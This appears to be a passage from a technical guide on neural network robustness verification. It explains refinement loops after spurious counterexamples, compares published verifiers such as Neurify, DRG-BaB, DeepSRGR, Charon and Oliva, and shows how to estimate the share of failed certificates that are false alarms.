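- **Result:** all the class scores, the margin, and the distance from the original input in exact arithmetic.
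- **Environment:** the software versions, hardware, number format and batch size, along with the margin from each rerun.
- **Rounding:** whether the violation remains in the stored format, and the margin before and after rounding.
- **Origin:** the method that produced the candidate and, if it came from a bound, the values of w, b and B.

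## What to do when the candidate is spurious

A spurious candidate marks an input where the enclosure is too loose to prove the property. A verifier can tighten the enclosure there, bound the margin again and extract a new candidate. Repeating this gives a loop:

1. Bound the margin over the current region. If the bound is positive, the region is safe and needs no more work.
2. Otherwise, extract a candidate and run the network on it. If it is a real violation, stop.
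3. If it is spurious, use it to decide where to tighten the enclosure, usually by splitting the region in two.
4. Pick one of the remaining regions and return to step 1. If none remain, the property holds.

The loop follows counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000 for model checking, an automatic way of verifying hardware and software designs. Branch and bound has the same structure, but most versions use the candidate only in step 2 and choose the split without it. Li and colleagues call this blind refinement and propose using the candidate in step 3 as well.

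### How one split can settle a property

Two of the small networks from the first section had the margins |x − 0.5| + 0.1 and |x − 0.5| − 0.1 for x between −1 and 1. The property is true for the first margin and false for the second, but both certificates failed with the same spurious candidate, x = 1.

Suppose the verifier splits on ReLU(x − 0.5), which separates inputs above 0.5 from those below. For the margin |x − 0.5| + 0.1, the lower bound above 0.5 is now the constant 0.1. Below 0.5 it is 0.6 − x, which is also at least 0.1, so the property holds. For the margin |x − 0.5| − 0.1, the bound below 0.5 is 0.4 − x. This is lowest at x = 0.5, which becomes the new candidate. The real margin there is −0.1, so the candidate is a real violation.

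Splitting the ReLU works only if the verifier enforces the resulting condition, x ≤ 0.5. Plain bound propagation ignores this condition and still puts the minimum of 0.6 − x at x = 1, where the value is −0.4. Splitting the other ReLU also does not help, so the verifier runs out of splits without proving the property, even though it is true. The penalty term in β-CROWN, a linear program or a smaller input box can each enforce the condition.

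When the bounding step enforces these conditions, the loop always ends, because a network has a finite number of ReLUs. Once every ReLU in a region has a fixed state, the margin is linear there and the candidate attains its true minimum over that region. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially, so running time depends heavily on which ReLU the verifier splits and which region it visits next.

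### Refining the network instead of its bounds

Some CEGAR methods refine a simplified network. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) describes how to merge neurons to build a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's, so if the smaller network's output stays below a limit, the original's does too.

Merging arbitrary neurons would not guarantee this. The method first replaces each neuron with up to four copies, so that all of a copy's outgoing weights have the same sign and raising its value always moves the output in the same direction. It then merges only copies that share both the sign and the direction. For copies that raise the output, the merged neuron takes the largest incoming weight from each source and the sum of the outgoing weights, so its effect on the output is at least as large as that of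 the neurons it replaces.

A verifier then checks the smaller network. If the verifier returns a spurious candidate, the method looks for the merged neuron that distorts the original most at that input. To measure the distortion, it multiplies the difference in an incoming weight by the difference in the neuron's value, and keeps the largest product over the incoming weights. In one example, a merged neuron computing ReLU(4x1 − x2) replaces three original neurons, and the spurious candidate is (1, 0), where the merged neuron outputs 4.

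| Original neuron | Value at (1, 0) | Merged neuron's value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 − 2x2) | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| ReLU(4x1 − x2) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| ReLU(2x1 − 3x2) | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The method separates ReLU(x1 − 2x2) from the merged neuron and repeats the verification. In the worst case, it undoes every merge and verifies the original network.

Elboher and colleagues combined this method with the verifier Marabou on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The combination was faster than Marabou alone in most cases, although the network that settled the property still averaged 268.8 neurons, compared with 310 in the original. CLEVEREST, a 2022 method by Zhao and colleagues, adds adversarial attacks to speed up this kind of loop.

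After a certificate fails, structural refinement is less convenient than refining the bounds, because it requires building and verifying a new network. Bound refinement can reuse the ranges, coefficients and candidates from the failed run.

### Neurify, an early full loop

Neurify (2018) encloses each score between linear functions of the pixels. It then uses a linear solver to find an input in the ball where these functions allow a violation. If there is none, the property holds. If the solver returns an input, Neurify runs the network on it.

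When the candidate is spurious, Neurify splits on the unstable ReLU whose input has the most influence on the output, as measured by a gradient. It then gives the solver two new problems, each with an extra constraint that fixes the sign of the ReLU's input.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. They used 100 random images for each ε, given in 8-bit brightness levels, and limited each problem to one hour.

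| ε | Timeouts, bounds alone | Timeouts, with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 |

Refinement decided 46 more images at ε = 5 but only 10 more at ε = 10, where the initial bounds are much looser. The improvement at ε = 25 probably has a different cause. Larger balls are harder to prove safe, so most of the 55 images decided there must have violations. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern on fully connected networks, where counterexamples become common enough to find easily once the ball is large. An ordinary attack would probably have found many of the violations at ε = 25 sooner.

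### Choosing a split from the error at the candidate

Neurify's choice of ReLU does not depend on where the candidate is. DRG-BaB, the verifier that uses the closed-form candidate, measures the relaxation error at that point. For each unstable ReLU, let A be its coefficient in the linear bound and z* its input at the candidate. If A is negative, the score is

|A| × (value of the upper line at z* − ReLU(z*)).

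This is the ReLU's contribution to the error e(x*) from the earlier section. If A is positive, the bound uses the lower line and the score is 0. Li and colleagues leave out lower-line errors because the verifier can already reduce them by tuning those lines' slopes, whereas it cannot tune the upper line, which depends only on the ends of the range.

The paper illustrates the idea with two ReLUs of equal weight. One has inputs in [−2, 18] and the other in [−4, 4], so a rule based on width would split the wide one. At the candidate, the wide ReLU's input is 8 and the narrow one's is 0.

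| Range | Upper line | z* | Line's value | ReLU's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 18] | 0.9z + 1.8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| [−4, 4] | 0.5z + 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Splitting the narrow ReLU removes twice as much error at the candidate, so width is a poor guide to which ReLU to split. But comparing the largest possible errors would also favour the narrow ReLU, because the wide one's error is never more than 1.8, so this example does not show why a candidate is necessary. A ReLU with input range [−10, 10] shows this better. Its error can reach 5, but if its input at the candidate is 10, the error there is 0 and splitting it removes none.

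The experiments compared DRG-BaB with two other splitting rules. BaBSR estimates the benefit of each split from information the verifier already has. FSB tries several splits and compares the results, which takes more computation.

| Benchmark | BaBSR, mean branches (median) | DRG-BaB, mean branches (median) | FSB, mean branches (median) | Mean time, BaBSR / DRG-BaB / FSB (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
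| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) | 9.8 / 7.1 / 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) | 25.2 / 30.9 / 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) | 40.7 / 29.4 / 26.1 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0) | 996 (0) | 651 (0) | 8.5 / 9.6 / 8.4 |

DRG-BaB's results are mixed. On Deep, its mean was 8 branches and BaBSR's was 1,699, but a few hard problems must account for nearly all of the difference, because BaBSR's median was already 1. On Wide, DRG-BaB needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of problems, but its mean was 58% higher. With about 100 problems, two extra runs of a million branches each would be enough to cause that. DRG-BaB had a shorter median time than FSB on all four benchmarks, but a longer mean time on three of them.

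Li and colleagues also changed one part of the score at a time to see how much each part matters.

| Score | Mean branches, Deep | Mean branches, Wide |
|---|---|---|
| DRG-BaB | 8 | 52,884 |
| Error at the centre of the box, not at the candidate | 11 | 79,847 |
| Upper line's intercept, with no location | 11,385 | 96,097 |
| Real network's gradient in place of A | 310,939 | 695,209 |

Replacing the candidate with the centre of the box barely increased the number of branches on Deep but increased it by about 50% on Wide. The medians did not change on either network, so the candidate seems to help mainly on the hardest problems. Using A instead of the real gradient matters much more, because the real gradient is zero for any ReLU that is inactive at the candidate, even if that ReLU adds a large error to the bound.

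Leaving out lower-line errors also cut the mean number of branches on problems that both versions solved, from 43,855 to 578 on Base, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide and from 976 to 9 on Deep. This supports the score for verifiers that tune their slopes, but the result may not carry over to verifiers with fixed slopes. In the small network with margin |x − 0.5| + 0.1, both ReLUs raise the margin and would score 0. A verifier that tunes its slopes doesn't need to split either ReLU, because equal slopes already prove the property. A verifier with DeepPoly's fixed slopes does need a split, but the tied scores don't help it choose which ReLU to split.

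### Ruling out a whole region

Yang, Li and colleagues refine the bounds without using a candidate in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020). Their tool, DeepSRGR, starts from DeepPoly's enclosure and keeps only the part where a competing class scores at least as high as the correct one. They call this part a spurious region if it contains no real violation.

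DeepSRGR uses linear programs to find how far each pixel and each unstable ReLU's input can vary within the region. It then runs DeepPoly again with these narrower ranges. If the constraints cannot be satisfied, or the new bound is positive, no violation exists for that competing class. This resembles the zonotope input refinement in an earlier section, but the linear programs also tighten the hidden neurons' ranges directly.

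In the paper's example, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. The correct class scores ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.5), and the competing class scores ReLU(x1 − x2). Only the second ReLU is unstable, with inputs in [−2, 2]. Replacing it with its upper line gives

margin ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5.

The bound is lowest at (−1, −1), where it equals −0.5, so the certificate fails. Any violation must make the right-hand side zero or negative, which is possible only if x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ −2/3. Under the same condition, the unstable ReLU's input lies in [−1/3, 1]. Its new upper line is 0.75z + 0.25, and the bound becomes

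margin ≥ 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 2.25.

This is at least 0.25 over the remaining inputs, which proves the property after one round of refinement and without any splitting.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepSRGR on 50 handwritten digits for each of four networks, with balls large enough to be challenging.

| Network | ε | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | DeepSRGR's average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
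| 3 layers of 100 neurons | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 |
| 6 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 |
| 6 layers of 200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 |
| 9 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 |

The number of proofs rose from 72 to 127, but the linear programs were slow to solve. On the largest network, DeepSRGR averaged about two and a half hours per image on a server that could run up to 96 processes at once.

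DeepSRGR returns only "yes" or "unknown", so it cannot refute a false property. Yang and colleagues explain that concrete counterexamples are hard to construct in their setting, but the closed-form rule works with DeepPoly's bounds. In the example, it gives (−1, −1), where the real margin is 0.5. Running the network on such a candidate in each round would let DeepSRGR's loop find violations too.

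### Alternating between attack and proof

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes Charon, a tool that gets its candidates by running a PGD attack on the region. If PGD finds no violation, Charon tries to prove the region safe with intervals or zonotopes. If the proof fails, it splits the input box in two and repeats both steps on each half. Smaller boxes tighten the enclosure and leave fewer local optima where PGD can get stuck.

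Charon uses the attack's final input to help choose the abstract domain and where to split the box. The choices depend on the margin and gradient size at that input, its distance from the centre of the box, and the box's average width. Charon then splits the range of one input dimension somewhere between the centre and the final input. Anderson and colleagues trained the rule for these choices on only 12 problems from a collision-avoidance network.

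The basic loop may never end. For example, if the margin is |x|, the only violation is the tie at x = 0. PGD may stop at x = 0.0000001, while any interval containing 0 has a lowest margin of 0, so Charon keeps splitting the interval. To guarantee that the loop ends, Anderson and colleagues let Charon accept as a counterexample any input whose margin is at most a small positive number δ. This makes Charon "δ-complete", meaning it either proves the property or returns an input within δ of violating it.

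The input Charon returns may be harmless. For example, if the margin is |x| + δ/2, the property is true, but Charon can return x = 0 as a counterexample because the margin there is δ/2, which is less than δ. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that δ can cause false positives, but users can make it as small as they like.

On 585 problems, Charon found 123 violations, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal, an interval-based verifier, found none. ReluVal does not search for counterexamples, so comparing it with Charon mainly shows the benefit of including any attack. The test problems also suited input splitting, because only pixels above a brightness threshold could change, and they could only get brighter.

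### Visiting the most suspicious subproblems first

Branch and bound must resolve every subproblem to prove a property, so the order in which it visits them matters little. If the property is false, it can stop at the first real violation, so a good order can save a lot of time. ABONN and Oliva, two 2025 verifiers from overlapping teams, are designed to reach that violation sooner.

Both rank subproblems with the score from the section on attacks, a weighted average of search depth and how badly the bound fails. A proved subproblem scores minus infinity, and one with a confirmed counterexample scores plus infinity. Each parent takes the higher of its two children's scores, so the verifier can follow high scores down from the original problem.

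Oliva has a greedy version that always picks the child with the higher score and a version based on simulated annealing, which makes more random choices early in the search. If the two children's scores differ by d, the annealing version picks one at random with probability exp(−d/T), and otherwise picks the higher-scoring child. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round. For d = 0.2, the chance of a random pick is about 82% at the start and under 2% after 300 rounds.

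Zhang and colleagues compared Oliva with a baseline that uses the same bounds and splitting rule but visits subproblems in the order it creates them. Each problem had a limit of 1,000 seconds. The table shows results for Oliva's greedy version.

| Network | Problems | Solved by baseline | Solved by Oliva | Median speedup | Largest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 1.04 | 22.0 |
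| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 1.10 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 6.93 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 2.80 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 2.95 | 68.4 |

The overall median speedup was 2.2. The paper's abstract says that changing the order will not reduce performance, but in the worst case Oliva took about 50 times as long as the baseline.

On violated properties that both methods decided, the median speedup was about 2.5 on Base and 3 on Deep. On true properties, the two methods took about the same time, as expected. The larger speedups in the table therefore probably come from problems the baseline could not finish within the limit.

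Fukuda and colleagues report the same pattern for ABONN on the smaller MNIST network, where it was faster on violated properties and made almost no difference on true ones. On CIFAR-10 Deep, ABONN was also faster on true properties, which surprised them. They suggest that its search order led to better choices of which ReLU to split. They plot the running times but don't give separate speedup figures for violated and true properties. Overall, ABONN solved 106 of 115 problems on CIFAR-10 Base, compared with 27 for the baseline.

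It is unclear how much of the gain comes from judging suspicion well. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight λ from 0 to 1 on 25 problems, and Oliva's average speedup stayed between 3.39 and 4.69. At λ = 1, the score depends only on depth, so the deepest subproblem ranks first. Much of the speedup may therefore come from exploring deep subproblems early, whereas the baseline searches the tree level by level.

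The comparison with α,β-CROWN is also hard to interpret. Greedy Oliva solved 539 of the 690 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 307, but α,β-CROWN relies on a GPU to process many subproblems at once, and the description of the test machine lists eight processor cores and no GPU. Neither paper measures how much of the speedup on violated properties would remain if a strong PGD attack ran first.

Random choices can help on difficult cases. On 34 violated problems, repeated runs of Oliva's annealing version found several violations that ABONN missed. On one problem, ABONN found nothing even when run past the time limit. But repeated runs take more total time. In single runs, Oliva's greedy version solved more problems than the annealing version (539 against 510).

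### When to refine, attack again or report "unknown"

Two numbers help track an unfinished search. L is the lowest bound among the open subproblems, and U is the lowest real margin found anywhere in the ball. While L ≤ 0 < U, the property is undecided.

Refinement is worth continuing while L is rising or the number of open subproblems is falling. Most successful searches finish early. On CIFAR-10 Base, DRG-BaB's median time was 3.6 seconds, but a few long runs raised the mean to 29 seconds. When many certificates have failed, it makes sense to give each a short run before spending hours on any of them.

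Repeated tightening without splits can stall. Yang and colleagues raised DeepSRGR's limit from 5 rounds to 20 for 15 properties it had failed to prove, and it then proved two of them. Raising the limit to 50 gave no more proofs. In the regions DeepSRGR never ruled out, no ReLU became stable after the ninth round. If several rounds pass without a newly stable ReLU, splitting is a better use of the time.

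Another attack is worth running when refinement produces a candidate with a lower real margin than any earlier input. The attack should start from that candidate but search the whole ball, not just the current subproblem. If new starting points keep leading to the same positive margin, more attacks of the same kind are unlikely to help. If L and U are both very close to zero, rounding error may determine the result, and more splitting may not settle it.

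If time runs out with L ≤ 0 < U, the correct answer is "unknown". It helps to report L, U, the time limit and the attacks used along with that answer.

It may still be possible to prove robustness on a smaller ball. For one image and the network with three layers of 100 neurons, DeepPoly could prove robustness up to ε = 0.045 and DeepSRGR up to 0.060. If an attack finds a violation at some larger ε, the true robustness limit for that image lies between 0.060 and that ε.

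For networks with few inputs, one can also compute an upper bound on the share of the input box that might be misclassified. Yang and colleagues do this by adding up the volumes of boxes around the regions that DeepSRGR cannot rule out. In more than 75% of their tests on collision-avoidance networks, this bound was less than a tenth of the one from DeepPoly alone. Even when the share is small, violations may be easy to find, because an attack can search for them directly.

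## Measuring how often failed certificates are false alarms

The share of failures that are false alarms, measured over many inputs, indicates how much tighter bounds would help. If the share is high, they would turn many failures into proofs, but if it is low, most of the failed properties are false and no improvement in the bounds can prove them.

### Three rates

Three different rates can answer this question, and they are easy to confuse.

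| Rate | What it counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm share | Failed certificates whose property is true | All failed certificates |
| Miss rate | True properties whose certificate fails | All true properties |
| Confirmation rate | Candidates on which the network violates the property | All candidates run |

The false-alarm share and the miss rate both count false alarms, but the share divides them by all failed certificates and the miss rate divides them by all true properties, so the two can differ widely. Suppose a verifier misses 10% of true properties. If 900 of 1,000 properties are true, it produces 90 false alarms and 100 correct failures, so the false-alarm share is 47%. If only 500 are true, it produces 50 false alarms and 500 correct failures, and the share drops to 9%. The verifier is equally precise in both cases, so the miss rate is better for comparing verifiers.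 The false-alarm share is more useful for interpreting a single failure, but only if that failure comes from a set of problems similar to the one used to measure the share.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether failures are counted by image or by margin. If four of an image's nine margins fail and only one of them has a real violation, counting by image gives one correct failure, while counting by margin gives one correct failure and three false alarms. It makes sense to leave out images that the network misclassifies without any change, since x0 itself is then a violation.

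Papers use opposite names for a false alarm. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) calls it a "false negative" because a positive result there is a proof of robustness. Anderson and colleagues treat a counterexample as the positive result, so when Charon returns a harmless input, they call it a "false positive". Anyone comparing error rates from two papers needs to know which result each one calls positive.

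### A worked count

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the estimate narrows. A verifier certifies 620 of 1,000 correctly classified images. Running one candidate through the network for each of the 380 failures confirms 60 violations, and a local search from the candidates brings the total to 250. A complete verifier then proves 90 of the remaining 130 images robust, refutes 30 and runs out of time on 10.

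| After this step | Proved | Refuted | Open | False-alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 620 | 0 | 380 | 0 to 100% |
| Candidates | 620 | 60 | 320 | 0 to 84.2% |
| Local search | 620 | 250 | 130 | 0 to 34.2% |
| Complete verifier | 710 | 280 | 10 | 23.7 to 26.3% |

The final range for the false-alarm rate is 90/380 to 100/380, depending on how many of the ten open properties are true. The denominator stays at 380 because the rate describes the original bounds. Attacks can only lower the upper end of the range, so raising the lower end requires proofs.

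The miss rate is between 90/710 and 100/720, or 12.7 to 13.9%. The confirmation rate is 60/380, or 15.8%, but at least 90 of the 380 candidates could not be confirmed because their properties are true. Among the 280 to 290 false properties, candidates exposed about 21%.

If the complete verifier is too slow to run on all 130 open images, running it on a random sample of them gives an estimate. Picking the images whose bounds came closest to passing would bias the estimate, because those images are probably more likely to be robust. Even if every answer were known, a share of about 24% measured on 380 failures would have a 95% margin of error of roughly four percentage points due to sampling error.

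### Certified accuracy and attacked accuracy

Papers usually report these results as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with a proof of robustness, and attacked accuracy, the share that the network still classifies correctly after an attack. Maleki and Adibi point out that the true share of robust inputs lies between the two. In the worked count, certified accuracy was 62% and attacked accuracy was 75% after the local search. The 13-point gap is the 130 open images, and dividing it by the 38% that failed gives the upper limit of 34.2%.

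A second, tighter verifier can narrow the gap by raising the lower bound on how many inputs are robust. Maleki and Adibi's method first runs a verifier that needs little compute, then passes only the inputs it fails to certify to one that needs more. An input counts as robust if either verifier proves it robust.

They tested this on two digit classifiers, each with 500 hidden ReLUs. LP-cert, the faster verifier, uses a linear relaxation. SDP-cert, the slower one, uses semidefinite programming (SDP), which also constrains the products of pairs of neuron values. One network, LP-NN, was trained to do well under the kind of bound LP-cert computes. The other, Grad-NN, was trained with a different, SDP-based method. We can calculate from the published percentages how many of LP-cert's failures were false alarms.

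| Network | ε | Certified by LP-cert | Certified by either verifier | Broken by PGD | False-alarm share for LP-cert | Miss rate for LP-cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN | 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 10% | 79–83% | 52–53% |
| Grad-NN | 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 16% | 81% | 83% |
| Grad-NN | 0.20 | 14% | 68% | 28% | 63–67% | 79–81% |
| Grad-NN | 0.25 | 14% | 36% | 58% | 26–33% | 61–67% |
| LP-NN | 0.10 | 82% | 88% | 12% | 33% | 7% |
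| LP-NN | 0.15 | 80% | 84% | 12% | 20–40% | 5–9% |
| LP-NN | 0.20 | 78% | 82% | 16% | 18–27% | 5–7% |
| LP-NN | 0.25 | 78% | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0% |

How often a failed certificate is a false alarm depends heavily on how the network was trained. Grad-NN and LP-NN are about equally robust at ε = 0.10, but LP-cert fails to certify more than half of the robust inputs on Grad-NN and only 7% on LP-NN. A failed LP-cert certificate is therefore weak evidence of a real violation on Grad-NN, but more likely than not indicates one on LP-NN.

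When the radius ε increases from 0.10 to 0.25, the false-alarm share on Grad-NN falls from about 80% to about 30%, while the miss rate rises. More of the properties are false at the larger radius, so more of LP-cert's failures are correct, even though LP-cert has not become more precise.

These figures are rough. Every percentage is even, which would fit a sample of only 50 images. The SDP-cert results are also identical for the two networks at every radius, even the average running times to a hundredth of a minute. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, so some of the LP-NN figures may be wrong. The last row doesn't depend on SDP-cert, because LP-cert and PGD together account for every image.

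### How much one constraint can matter

Maleki and Adibi also ran SDP-cert with some of its constraints removed, which changes only the tightness of the bound. On Grad-NN at ε = 0.15, the full version certified 84% of the images and PGD found adversarial examples for the other 16%, so none of the failed certificates were false alarms.

The loosest version leaves out three constraints on each ReLU. It certified no images, and 84% of its failures were false alarms. Restoring one constraint, that a ReLU's output is never negative, brought certification back to 84% of images and reduced the false-alarm share to 0%. All three versions used the same network and radius. The middle version took an average of 144 minutes per image, compared with 318 for the full version.

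Certificates can also fail for reasons other than a loose relaxation, such as the solver not converging. At ε = 0.25 on Grad-NN, LP-cert certified 14% of the images, SDP-cert certified 22%, and together they certified 36%. The two methods therefore certified no images in common, although SDP-cert should be tighter. Maleki and Adibi explain that the SDP solver often fails to converge on some inputs. Solver failures and timeouts are therefore worth recording separately from completed runs with a negative bound.

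### Networks trained for certification

Adversarial training usually makes a network hard to attack but leaves it hard to certify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that verifiers cannot certify such networks in a reasonable time, despite steady progress in verification. A failed certificate on one of these networks is therefore weak evidence of a violation.

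Certified training reduces the problem by including a verifier's bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which those bounds are tight. Plain intervals give the loosest bounds but work best for this, because tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth and harder to optimise. The drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images. Recent methods combine adversarial and certified training, for example by taking a weighted average of the margin under attack and the interval bound on the margin. Giving the bound more weight makes the network easier to certify.

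Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with a mixed method of this kind. α,β-CROWN processed 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. If it found a counterexample for every correctly classified image that it neither proved robust nor timed out on, only the timeouts can be false alarms, so they give an upper limit on the false-alarm share.

| Data and ε | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible false-alarm share |
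|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 18% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 30% |

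At ε = 8/255, nearly every uncertified image has a known violation. At ε = 2/255, more than half of the wide network's uncertified images are undecided. The standard network has higher certified accuracy at this radius, but the wide one could still be more robust, because its true robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the standard network's lies between 66.0% and 72.6%.

The smaller radius probably isn't the only reason for the difference, because each network was trained for its own ε. The networks for 8/255 also have much lower accuracy to begin with, which suggests that training them to be easier to certify reduced their accuracy more.

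All these results are for L-infinity balls and may not carry over to other norms. De Palma notes that two other kinds of certificate work best for L2 balls. One bounds how fast the network's output can change, and the other adds random noise to the input and gives a probabilistic guarantee. Someone working with L2 balls would need to measure the false-alarm share for that norm and the certification method they use.

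### What a simple verifier left unsolved in 2026

The 2026 verification competition gives more recent evidence across several kinds of network. One entrant, SuperSimple, does roughly what someone with a failed certificate would do first. It runs PGD, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and slope-tuned CROWN. It never splits the problem, and it returns "unknown" if the bounds are too weak.

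A problem that SuperSimple leaves unsolved is a false alarm if one of the strongest complete tools proves it, and a violation that PGD missed if one of them refutes it. For each benchmark, the table uses the highest number of proofs and the highest number of violations that any one tool achieved.

| Benchmark | Problems | SuperSimple: proved / refuted | Unsolved | False alarms | Missed violations | Still open | False-alarm share |
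|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| malbeware | 150 | 120 / 29 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| cora | 180 | 21 / 126 | 33 | 4 | 1 | 28 | 3–20% |
| safenlp | 1,080 | 161 / 662 | 257 | 257 | 0 | 0 | 28% |
| dist-shift | 72 | 53 / 8 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 58% |
| acasxu | 186 | 54 / 38 | 94 | 85 | 9 | 0 | 64% |
| relusplitter | 120 | 28 / 24 | 68 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 74% |
| linearizenn | 60 | 14 / 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
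| cifar100 | 200 | 0 / 33 | 167 | 127 | 0 | 40 | 64–84% |
| tinyimagenet | 200 | 0 / 35 | 165 | 139 | 4 | 22 | 70–81% |

The denominator in the last column is the number of problems that SuperSimple did not prove, including those it refuted, because sound bounds would have failed on those too.

The false-alarm share runs from 3% to 98%, so there is no typical value to apply to a new network. The mix of true and false properties explains part of the range. The miss rate is almost the same on safenlp and acasxu, at about 61%, but the false-alarm share is much lower on safenlp because most of its properties are false.

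After PGD fails, however, most of the remaining problems on these benchmarks are false alarms. Of the 841 that SuperSimple left unsolved, the property was true for at least 737 (88%), and only 14 were known to be missed violations. If PGD finds nothing on problems like these, the property is therefore probably true and the bounds too loose, but this is not a proof.

The selection of problems inflates some of these figures. The team that proposed cifar100 and tinyimagenet removed every problem that plain CROWN could prove, so SuperSimple had no easy proofs to find there. Without these two benchmarks, false alarms still make up at least 471 of 509 unsolved problems (93%). The relusplitter benchmark also includes networks that its authors rewrote to make more ReLUs unstable without changing what the networks compute. "Unsolved" includes timeouts and errors, and SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

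Individual tools solved every problem in six of these benchmarks (safenlp, acasxu, dist-shift, linearizenn, malbeware and relusplitter), so the answers are available. Anyone measuring another verifier can run its bounds on these problems and count the false alarms without running a complete verifier.

### When another tool's proof is the only evidence

These counts can be wrong because they rely on the other tools' proofs being correct. On the competition's vision transformer benchmark, for example, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. If ACT's proofs are correct, all 77 of α,β-CROWN's failures were false alarms.

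Nobody refuted any of ACT's answers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The benchmark excludes every image on which PGD with 1,000 restarts found a violation, so a wrong proof would be hard to expose. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The Marabou error described earlier affected this benchmark too. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that Marabou had reported proofs for every problem in it.

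One solution is to build test problems whose answers follow from their construction.

### False alarms by construction

Let s be a number between −2 and 2, and let the margin be

m = 0.5 + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s).

Because s + 1 is larger than s and a ReLU never decreases, the first ReLU is always at least as large as the second. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, so any failed certificate must be a false alarm.

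Bounding each ReLU separately loses this relationship. The first ReLU has inputs in [−1, 3], so DeepPoly's rule gives it the lower line s + 1. The second has inputs in [−2, 2] and the upper line 0.5s + 1. The bound becomes

m ≥ 0.5 + (s + 1) − (0.5s + 1) = 0.5s + 0.5.

Its lowest value is −0.5, at s = −2, where the real margin is 0.5. Plain intervals give a looser bound of −1.5. The proof still fails after tuning the lower slope, because the best slope, 0.5, gives a bound of exactly 0, and a proof needs a positive bound. The linear program from the earlier section also gives 0.

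Splitting on the sign of s shows that the margin is always positive. If s is positive, both ReLUs are active and the margin is 1.5. If s is zero or negative, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is at least 0.5.

Larger versions of this example are harder to verify. One version changes the constant from 0.5 to 0.1 and replaces the single pair of ReLUs with the average over ten pairs, each with its own s. The true margin is at least 0.1, but even with the best slopes the bound is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. On the branch where every split ReLU is inactive, each split raises the bound by only 0.05, so the verifier needs nine splits before the bound is positive.

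*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) describes nine ways to build robust test problems, one of which uses pairs like these. Another computes the exact distance to the nearest violation and sets ε just below it. A third places two ReLUs so that at least one is always active, although a relaxation may treat both as inactive at once. Since all the properties are true, a verifier's miss rate is the share of problems it leaves unsolved.

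They ran five verifiers on 225 problems, with a limit of 600 seconds each. The table covers the 168 problems from the six constructions that four of the verifiers could all handle.

| Construction | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one ReLU of each pair active | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| ε just below the exact limit | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 |
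| Worst case at a corner of the box | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| Paired ReLUs, as in the example | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| Output constant over the whole box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Layers that shrink any change to the input | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 168 | 142 | 122 | 142 | 143 |
| Miss rate | | 15% | 27% | 15% | 15% |

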